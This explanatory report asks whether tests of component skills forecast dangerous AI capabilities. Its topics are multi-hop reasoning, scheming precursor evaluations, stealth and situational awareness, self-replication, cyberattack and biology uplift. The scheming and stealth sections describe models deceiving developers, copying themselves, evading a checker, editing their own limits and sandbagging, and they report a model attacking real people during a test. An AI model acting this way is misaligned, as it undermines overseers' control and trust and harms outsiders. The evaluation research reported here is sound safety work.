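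*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only about half of the combined questions correctly. A common mistake is to give the bridge, or intermediate answer, as the final one. Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model might answer "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen".

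### With and without written steps

Writing down the bridge, which is the answer to the first hop, turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. A model that must answer immediately has to find both facts in one pass through its layers, and it can't look up the second until it has found the first. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt tested it in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.)

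| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro figures, Greenblatt followed each question with filler text that counted from 1 to 300. The filler contains nothing relevant, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%.

Accuracy on short chains predicts accuracy on long ones poorly. If every added hop multiplied the success rate by 0.6, Gemini 3 Pro would answer 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop questions. Its three-hop score fits this pattern, but every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. When the facts were in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy also fell by more with each added hop, from 99% at three hops to 81%, 58% and 29% at four, five and six.

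The gap is a poor guide to future models too. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. As a test, Gao asked whether any model would be able by 2026 to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. Rohan Subramani later found GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at such questions (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, 2026). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the length of task models can do without written reasoning doubles every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of about three minutes.

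### When joining comes long after the facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch to see how long the ability to combine facts can lag behind knowledge of the facts themselves. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 facts in all. The training data contained each of these facts on its own, plus about 270,000 two-hop facts derived by chaining pairs of facts from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

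| Training steps | Facts in the training data | New combinations from the 95% | Combinations from the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 | Over 99% | At most 9.2% | None |
| About 700,000 | Over 99% | Almost all | None |

The network took about 50 times as long to learn to combine facts as it took to fit the training data. This delay is an example of grokking, here with facts instead of arithmetic.

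Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute the delay to two competing solutions. The network can memorise every two-hop fact separately, which means storing about 310,000 facts. Or it can look up the first hop in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, which requires a second copy of many single facts, but never more than 80,000 in total. The network learns the memorising solution first, then slowly moves to the one that stores fewer facts.

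The delay therefore depends on the data, so tracking the same list of parts could give a very long warning or none. When the training set had 18 two-hop facts for each one-hop fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. At that ratio, the training set contained nearly every combination that the facts allow, since each first hop has only about 19 possible continuations.

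An internal measurement would have helped only if it tested whether the network used the bridge. The bridge was readable in the middle layers from the start of the delay, but its effect on the answer grew over time. The researchers measured this effect by swapping in the corresponding state from another question and checking whether the prediction changed.

For the 5%, a warning based on knowledge of the facts would have been a false alarm. The network still couldn't combine these facts after 2 million steps, because its upper layers had copies only of facts that had served as a second hop in training, and none of the 5% had. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found something similar in real language models. After finetuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two of them but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. The same explanation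 may apply, since a natural fact has probably appeared in many combinations during pretraining.

Models can also lose the ability to combine facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built transformers that pass the bridge explicitly from one round of computation to the next. When they trained these models to predict every token, as language models do, accuracy on new two-hop questions rose and then declined. The models still recalled both facts, so testing each fact separately would not have revealed the decline.

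### Right answers without the bridge

The simplest way for a model to skip the bridge fact is to have seen the question's subject and the answer together. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" without using her birth year, because its training text often mentions her and the country together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared in the same training text. Without such a filter, a high score may not mean that the model can combine facts it has never seen together.

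Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B, using only examples where the model answered both hops and the combined question correctly. They used the logit lens, which turns a network's state after each layer into a ranking of possible words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually ranked high in the middle layers. For example, "authentic" ranked high there when the model went from "bogus" to "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director hardly ever appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of the examples had either a clear trace of an intermediate value or almost none.

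The arrangement of the model's word representations predicted which route it took. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the representation of any input gives a result close to the correct output, so the network can go straight to the answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge (*r*² = 0.65). Accuracy was only weakly related to the trace (*r*² = 0.22), so the direct route isn't just a worse method.

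The logit lens can miss information stored in another form, although a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results. The choice of examples also limits what the results show about early warning, because the model knew both hops in every case. Ordinary questions about each hop would therefore have worked as component tests, while searching the model's internals for the bridge would have failed on many tasks.

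Questions about the parts may not always work either. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the single facts speeds up learning but isn't necessary. A model could presumably learn to answer two-hop questions without practising the one-hop questions an evaluator would ask.

### A ten-step path in one step

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* gives a stronger example, a task whose step-by-step solution should be practically impossible to learn. The task uses a graph with many separate paths leading out of one central node. The model memorises which nodes are neighbours, then receives the last node of a path and must name the first node after the centre.

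Finding the first node by working backwards one link at a time would take up to ten lookups. As with the permutation chains, a learner scored only on its final answer should need exponentially long to discover this method. Yet transformers trained on the links and on 75% of the paths named the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

They could do this because they placed the nodes of each path close together in their internal space. Suppose the first nodes of three paths have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an end node has the vector (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives similarities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, so the end node belongs to the second path. The model needs one comparison, however long the path is. The paper calls this geometric memory, in contrast to associative memory, which only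 records which nodes are neighbours.

An evaluator who waited for the model to master two-step and then three-step paths would be tracking skills that this solution doesn't use. The clustering is a different precursor. It also appeared in models that had learned only the links and had not yet seen any path question. Brief further training on the first node alone then gave these models high accuracy on unseen paths. When the researchers froze the node vectors so that clusters couldn't form, models failed at the task.

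So far, the evidence for this comes only from artificial graphs, and the main graph suits the shortcut unusually well because knowing which path a node belongs to is enough to answer. Geometric memory also forms later than associative memory. On a small graph, a wide network took about two training steps to store the links and about 100 to form the geometry. A model would therefore pass a test of the links long before the clusters existed.

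### Training a model to combine its skills

If a model has learned separate skills but can't combine them, later training might teach it to. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that change strings of letters. For example, one function reduces doubled letters to single ones and another reverses the string, so applying both turns "glass" into "salg". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model couldn't guess from the names what they did.

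In the first stage, the model learned each function separately. In the second, it saw only the functions' names and practised with some of them, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second-stage training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
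|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time. If success depended only on applying each function correctly, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. It could write out its reasoning, so a lack of latent recall doesn't explain the shortfall. More than half of its failures on triples came from ignoring the combination. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

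The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string combinations alone, it solved 35%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely after the same string training. The basic skills therefore look like prerequisites here, but training on an unrelated task improved the model's ability to combine them. A developer could improve a dangerous combination of skills without training on anything that resembles it.

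Practice on combinations also mattered in other studies. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69% but rarely helped with problems that needed two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

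### Whether reinforcement learning needs a start

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially if the earlier supervised training had included two-part problems, but not at all if it had included only the separate skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create it.

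The two experiments may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues started with two parts, which their larger model could probably solve occasionally, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three. Starting with two might have worked for them too. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the more optimistic view of reinforcement learning. In its artificial grammar, reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

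Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show why component tests can be more informative than whole-task scores. They trained one model to solve problems forwards and another to use forward and backward methods at random. On problems with six to nine steps, the forward model initially scored 57% and the mixed model 47%. After the same reinforcement learning, the forward model scored 58% and the mixed model 96%, having learned within about 40 training steps which method suited which problem. Judging by the initial scores alone, the forward model would have seemed closer to a breakthrough, but testing each method separately would have shown the difference between the models.

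The number of parts isn't enough to predict when a model learns to combine them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before lopsided ones such as *a* + (*b* × (*c* − *d*)), although both contain three operations.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

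Sometimes a model already has the whole ability, but evaluators haven't found the right way to elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues showed this for image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). As in Okawa and colleagues' 2023 experiment, they trained diffusion models on simple shapes and left out one combination of properties. At a certain point in training, the models could draw the missing combination if the researchers adjusted their internal activity, but an ordinary prompt produced it only later.

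Filler text had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Pro. One of Greenblatt's questions was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. The model was the same in both cases, so there was no training period in which a warning could have appeared.

Even when the model does need more training, the delay can be short. Each reinforcement learning run by Krishnamurthy and colleagues took two to three hours on at most four GPUs. Larger models need far more compute, but here too the lead time depends mainly on when somebody starts the training.

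Once a model has the parts of a dangerous capability, evaluators therefore have to try to combine them, using tools, different prompts and some training on small combinations. The finetuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues rest on a similar idea. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety. The arithmetic model that gained nothing from reinforcement learning would have looked incapable of combining its skills, but adding two-part examples to the earlier training changed the result.

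## Scheming: a back-test of precursor tests

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. Researchers have to work out by argument which abilities it requires, whereas they know what a two-hop question requires because they designed it.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) names three requirements for scheming: the system must pursue goals, understand its own situation and be able to conclude that deception would help. These seem to depend on two simpler skills. The first is reasoning about itself, without which a system won't notice that its goals conflict with its developers' goals. The second is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, which a system needs in order to hide what it is doing. Pistillo and Stix's zones for scheming rest on much the same reasoning.

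In May 2024, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, built tests of these two skills as an early warning of scheming. It used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o but never published them. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets and finds that the early tests would have given poor warning.

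### The two sets of tests

In one self-reasoning task, the model must write an email that contains a certain word, but a filter scrambles that word whenever the model writes it. The model has to notice that something is changing its output and take the word off the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, the model orders supplies for a party where the user will learn their baby's sex. The doctor's email reveals the sex, so the model has to delete messages that the user might see.

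The scheming tests give the model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else. They then record whether it deceives or undermines them. Every task in both sets has three levels of difficulty, which differ in how much the prompt helps:

| Level | Filter task (precursor) | Self-copying task (scheming) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Explains the filter and names the file with the blocked words | Tells the model to pursue its goal at all costs, to ask whether its developers share the goal and, if they don't, to find a way round them, for example by copying itself elsewhere |
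| Medium | Suggests trying the phrase and looking for whatever blocks it | Tells the model to pursue its goal at all costs and to ask the same question, but suggests no response |
| Hard | Gives no hint | Tells the model only to pursue its goal at all costs |

Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. With that many runs, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points, so the small number of models and tasks adds more uncertainty than random variation between runs of the same test.

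The difficulty levels mostly worked as intended. From easy to medium, scores fell in 75.9% of comparisons and rose in 8.3% for the precursor tests, and fell in 55.3% and rose in 7.9% for the scheming tests. The rest were ties. Ties were much more common between medium and hard, because many models scored zero on both. A test on which most models score zero can't distinguish between them, so it can't predict anything about them.

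### Thresholds, order and regression

In the most direct check, Apollo Research searched for a pair of score thresholds that would work as an alarm. Suppose a developer raises the alarm when a model reaches 0.3 on the precursor tests and treats any score above 0.1 on the scheming tests as dangerous. A model that scores above 0.1 on scheming without reaching 0.3 on the precursors is a miss. Apollo Research tried ten thresholds for each kind of test, or 100 pairs, at each difficulty level.

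Some pairs of alarm and danger levels produced few misses, but often for a trivial reason. One pair set the alarm at 0.32 and the danger level at 0.85, which presumably few models reached. Misses were common when the alarm level was at or above the danger level. Apollo's researchers judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

They also counted false alarms (models that reached the alarm level without reaching the danger level) but considered these less important. The count is hard to interpret because a comparison of 22 finished models can't distinguish an early warning from a false one. If precursors do come first, some models should have the precursors without the scheming, and an alarm for such a model might be a correct warning about its successor.

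A second analysis compared the precursor scores with the scheming scores at the same difficulty. If models acquire the precursors first, the precursor scores should be higher. They mostly were at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. Both results are weak evidence about the order of acquisition, because the two scales have no common unit. One more hint in the hard filter task might have reversed the hard-level result without any change in the models.

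The third analysis fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but R² was low. Easy precursor tests predicted scores on easy scheming tests better than medium or hard precursor tests predicted scores at their own levels. Apollo Research describes the easy precursor tests as somewhat useful and the hard ones as neutral or actively misleading. Even the modest success at the easy level benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 2024 could have known which part of an unbuilt test would be the most predictable.

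The precursor test scores correlated at 0.816 with a general index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412, just short of the roughly 0.42 usually required for statistical significance with 22 models. If general ability were all that the two sets of tests had in common, their scores would correlate at 0.816 × 0.412, or 0.34, and the precursors would account for about 11% of the variation in scheming. A developer might then predict scheming nearly as well from general benchmarks.

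### Ability and inclination

Apollo's researchers offer two main explanations. First, the hard precursor tasks usually depend on a single unexpected insight. Even very capable models often score zero because they don't check whether a filter is changing their output, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. Second, the scheming tests measure both whether a model can scheme and whether it chooses to when it can.

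A scheming score combines a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to try. Suppose one model could carry out a scheme in 90% of runs but tries in only 10% of them. It scores 9% if the two are independent. A weaker model that could succeed in 30% of runs and always tries scores 30%, so it looks more dangerous. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less often on release than an earlier version from the same development process. The final training seems unlikely to have made the model less able to scheme, so its inclination probably changed.

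Differences in models' inclination to scheme can explain only some of the errors. A model with good precursor scores might not scheme because it isn't inclined to. But inclination can't explain why some models schemed despite poor precursor scores, since they showed both the ability and the inclination. Either the precursor tests missed skills that those models had, or the models schemed without those skills. A lack of inclination might also have lowered some precursor scores, since a cautious model may notice a safety filter and decide to leave it alone.

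The prompts make it harder to choose between these explanations. The prompt for the easy version of the self-copying task includes instructions to compare the model's goals with its developers' and suggestions for what to do if they conflict. These steps make up much of the self-reasoning that the precursor tests were supposed to measure, so a model could follow the instructions with little skill at self-reasoning. The hints may also explain why the easy tests predicted each other best, because both partly measure how well a model follows detailed instructions as an agent.

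Some critics doubt that prompted behaviour counts as scheming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, who argues that scheming requires intent and that the model must act of its own accord. This is a fair objection to using the tests as evidence of what models tend to do. It matters less for measuring ability, where a strong prompt is useful because it makes the result depend less on the model's inclinations.

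Tests of inclination need scenarios that don't push the model towards misbehaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the scenarios tried to provoke it. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against relying on any single such rate, because automatic scoring makes errors that are found only when a person reads the transcripts. If the scheming scores contain such errors, even a perfect precursor test would predict the scores poorly.

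On balance, Apollo Research's result counts against these tests more than against the idea of prerequisites. To show that scheming doesn't require self-reasoning, researchers would need to find a model that schemes without hints but fails easy, varied tests of self-reasoning. They could start by giving the precursor tasks again, with more help, to the models that schemed despite failing them. But developers have to act on the tests that exist, and specialists designed these to detect precursors to scheming. The suite was small, and Apollo calls its note less rigorous than a published paper, so other precursor tests may do better.

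### Measuring the target directly

Apollo Research advises evaluators to try building a direct test of the dangerous capability before relying on precursor tests. A direct test does not require evaluators to know which component skills are necessary, and a model that passes it has shown that it can combine them.

Testing directly for scheming gives no warning while the capability is still out of reach. If every current model scores zero, the results don't show how close the next one is to succeeding. Apollo's researchers concede that direct measurement isn't always possible with current models. One compromise is to use easier versions of the target test, with hints like Apollo's, as the early warning. A model that schemes only after detailed instructions already has many of the practical skills, and the number of hints it needs roughly indicates how far it is from scheming without them. Finding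 out whether success with hints predicts later success without them would take a separate back-test.

### Stealth and situational awareness

Google uses component tests for a different purpose, to argue that a model can't yet do serious harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) considers three ways a scheming model could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and distorting people's decisions. The report argues that all three require basic situational awareness and stealth that matches the best humans'. Situational awareness here means that the model can work out and use the relevant details of its deployment, and stealth means that it can get around basic oversight.

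In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalises violations, so the model scores best by working out when it can break the rules without being penalised. In one situational-awareness test, a settings file limits how much the model can write at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the model must notice the limit and change the file.

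Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational-awareness tests. Outside testers had found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google concluded that severe harm was nevertheless very unlikely, because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause it.

Inclination is less of a problem for this argument than it was for Apollo's comparison. If both skills are necessary, a model without them can't succeed, however strongly it is inclined to scheme. False alarms also matter less, because Google isn't using a high score to predict that harm will follow. But the argument fails if a model can cause the harm without those skills or if the tests miss a skill it has.

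Google's own transcripts are some reason to worry that the tests miss skills. Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the situational-awareness tests, yet in several transcripts it clearly recognised that it was a language model in an artificial environment. In an easier version of the settings-file task, it reasoned that this was probably a test of whether it would modify its own constraints. These findings are consistent, because recognising a test and making use of one's situation are different skills. But they show that a low score on the eleven tasks doesn't rule out situational awareness in the ordinary sense.

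Google's scores would also be hard to extrapolate because they barely changed between the two generations. Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on these tests and often did worse, although it roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on two machine-learning research tasks. Apollo's precursor scores, by contrast, may have followed general ability too closely to add much information. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes stealth and situational awareness as a capability level that the company tracks.

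### Out-of-context reasoning as a forecast

In an earlier project, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tried to predict situational awareness from one of its components. They define a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine Brad Pitt with amnesia, who reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but won't get it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

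They propose out-of-context reasoning, the use of facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention, as a building block. A model that encounters a safety test for the first time might have read a paper about that test during training, but the prompt won't mention the paper, so the model has to make the connection itself to exploit what it has read.

To measure this, Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would answer a question. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the models could not write out their reasoning.

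The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% when each description appeared in a single wording, barely above the 2% it scored without finetuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. A harder, two-hop version named only the company, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best model scored 9% on this version. When the training data also included examples from other chatbots, accuracy rose with model size in both families. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

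A further experiment showed how such knowledge could affect training. During reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model received up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for answering in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. Models trained on documents about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Models trained on everything except those documents never discovered the larger reward. Removing the knowledge prevented the behaviour in this setting, and Apollo's comparison lacked this kind of intervention.

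Berglund and colleagues wanted to help forecast when situational awareness would emerge, using a component that improves smoothly enough with scale to extrapolate. They gave no date or model size, so later events can confirm the direction of their forecast but not its timing. They called out-of-context reasoning only "plausibly" necessary, and warned that even a near-perfect score on their tests would not show a dangerous level of situational awareness.

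### Models that recognise tests

The forecast had the direction right. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues thought that base models like GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best and did not know that they were language models. By November 2025, Google was reporting the Gemini transcripts. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could tell tests from deployment when asked to. The two models differed in how readily they suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test, so here too a model's ability to recognise tests did not determine its inclination to mention them.

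Newer models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's testing, uses a stricter measure based on the model's internal activity, counting a transcript only if awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

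A model can often suspect that it is being tested without being able to tell tests from real work. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it would be wrong whenever the work was real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. This would be a failure of situational awareness by the 2023 definition, but it would count as a success in a simple tally of suspicions.

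Models also seem to recognise tests in a different way from the one the 2023 tests measured. Those tests excluded written reasoning, partly because people could read it and notice the danger. Gemini 3 Pro recognised artificial environments in its written reasoning, often from clues in the task itself. Models still need background knowledge to interpret such clues, so out-of-context reasoning may well contribute. But a developer who tracked only unwritten recall from training could have underestimated how soon models would suspect a test. To find out how much warning out-of-context reasoning gave, researchers would need scores for the models in between on the same chatbot test and on a fixed test of situational awareness.

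Evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini usually acts more safely when it recognises a test, but that recognising one sometimes causes it to misbehave. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* found that models act about the same whether or not they believe they are being tested, but questions whether that result is reliable. cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

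This matters for component tests because a model that recognises them could fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that had learned to scheme could then hide the skills that were supposed to give warning of scheming. Low scores on stealth and self-reasoning are therefore more trustworthy in models that can't yet recognise tests, so developers would have to collect this evidence early. Google looked for sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro and found none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The British institute predicted in May 2026 that oversight would become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that some of the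 properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

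## Replication, cyberattack and biology: scores on the parts and on the whole task

Scheming is hard to test because a model may be able to scheme but not do so during the test. Replication, cyberattack and laboratory biology are easier to test because an evaluator can set a safe version of the whole task, see whether a model or a person completes it, and compare the result with scores on the task's parts.

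### Replication in four parts

To replicate, a model would have to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, splits this into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute to run them on, copying the model onto that compute, and staying in operation (persistence).

If all four parts are necessary, a high average score doesn't show that a model can replicate. A model that scored 90% on three parts and 5% on the fourth would average 69%, but it could replicate in at most 5% of attempts. The separate scores are still useful to developers because they show which skill to watch.

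A model's lack of a skill gives no protection if somebody else can do that step for it. For example, a person could rent the servers. If a developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download them, so the model needs no skill to obtain them. The same scores are therefore more worrying for an open model than for a closed one.

Separate tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. A test of copying can start with the weights and a suitable computer already in place, whereas a model doing the whole task has to work with whatever it managed to obtain. Persistence is hard to test because it takes a long time. Suppose somebody has a 1% chance each day of finding a copy and shutting it down. The copy would survive a week-long test 93% of the time but would last three months only 40% of the time.

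A model's score on obtaining weights depends on the test's defences as well as the model's ability. The score may therefore overstate the risk to a company with better security than the test, or understate it for a company with worse security.

### Single skills and whole networks

Many cybersecurity tests give a model one problem, such as a program with a planted flaw, and check whether it solves it. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must complete a series of steps, each of which makes the next one possible. The UK AI Security Institute uses ranges of this kind.

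Scores on single skills put only loose limits on how well a model will do on a full attack in a cyber range. A model that completes each step of a 30-step attack 90% of the time in isolation would finish the whole attack in about 4% of attempts (0.9^30) if the steps were independent. If they were not, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. An attacker can also retry, and ten independent attempts at the 4% rate give about a 35% chance of at least one success.

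A range also requires the model to work out which skill it needs next, while a single-skill test usually makes this obvious. A model that is good at each step may therefore still fail the whole task, as in Yuan and colleagues' string experiment.

How far each attempt gets in a cyber range is probably a better guide than either single-skill scores or the number of completed attacks. Suppose one model usually stops at step 5 of a 30-step attack and another at step 25, and neither ever finishes. Both would score zero on completed attacks. If the second model always stops at the same step, learning one more skill might be enough for it to finish, so it could start completing attacks with very little warning.

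Ranges can miss some of what a model can do. Their steps follow the routes the builders planned, but a model may look for others, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it tried to attack people outside the test. Better tools and instructions can also raise a model's score sharply, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

In biology, the main worry is that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The whole task requires skills from both the model and the person, but written tests measure only the model's skills.

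Models do very well on those tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers turned off.

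The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was success at the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
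| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the third meets it. People with language models also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average.

The table shows that success on one component can be a poor guide to success on the whole task. In the group with language models, 53 people completed the cell task, but only four of them also completed the other two core tasks. Those two tasks limited the final result, so better cell culture made no visible difference to it. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

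Written tests grade the model's answer, so they leave out one component of the task, a novice's ability to recognise a bad answer. They also leave out manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

### A false alarm or a warning still running

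The trial is much weaker evidence of no effect than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. On the main measure, the data are consistent with anything from a fourfold reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

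When the researchers pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with no effect. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at every step except the last one in the DNA task. This suggests that the models helped people get further without helping them finish, as one would expect early in the development of a composite capability.

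The trial counts against reading the test scores as evidence that beginners with mid-2025 models could already do this work much more reliably. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected completion to rise from 12% to 27%, but it did not rise. The scores could still be a valid warning that such help will come later, since one trial of one generation of models can't show that a capability will never arrive.

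A warning that no result could cancel isn't very useful, though. Developers could state in advance which models the warning covers and what trial result would lead them to withdraw it. The obvious next test would be to repeat the trial with current models, and with more people or more time so that more participants complete the task.

Neither result would show how dangerous a skilled user could be. Hong and colleagues say that their trial is not an estimate of the worst case. It may understate the risk because beginners probably got less out of the models than practised users would. But the beginners also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial may overstate the risk in other ways.

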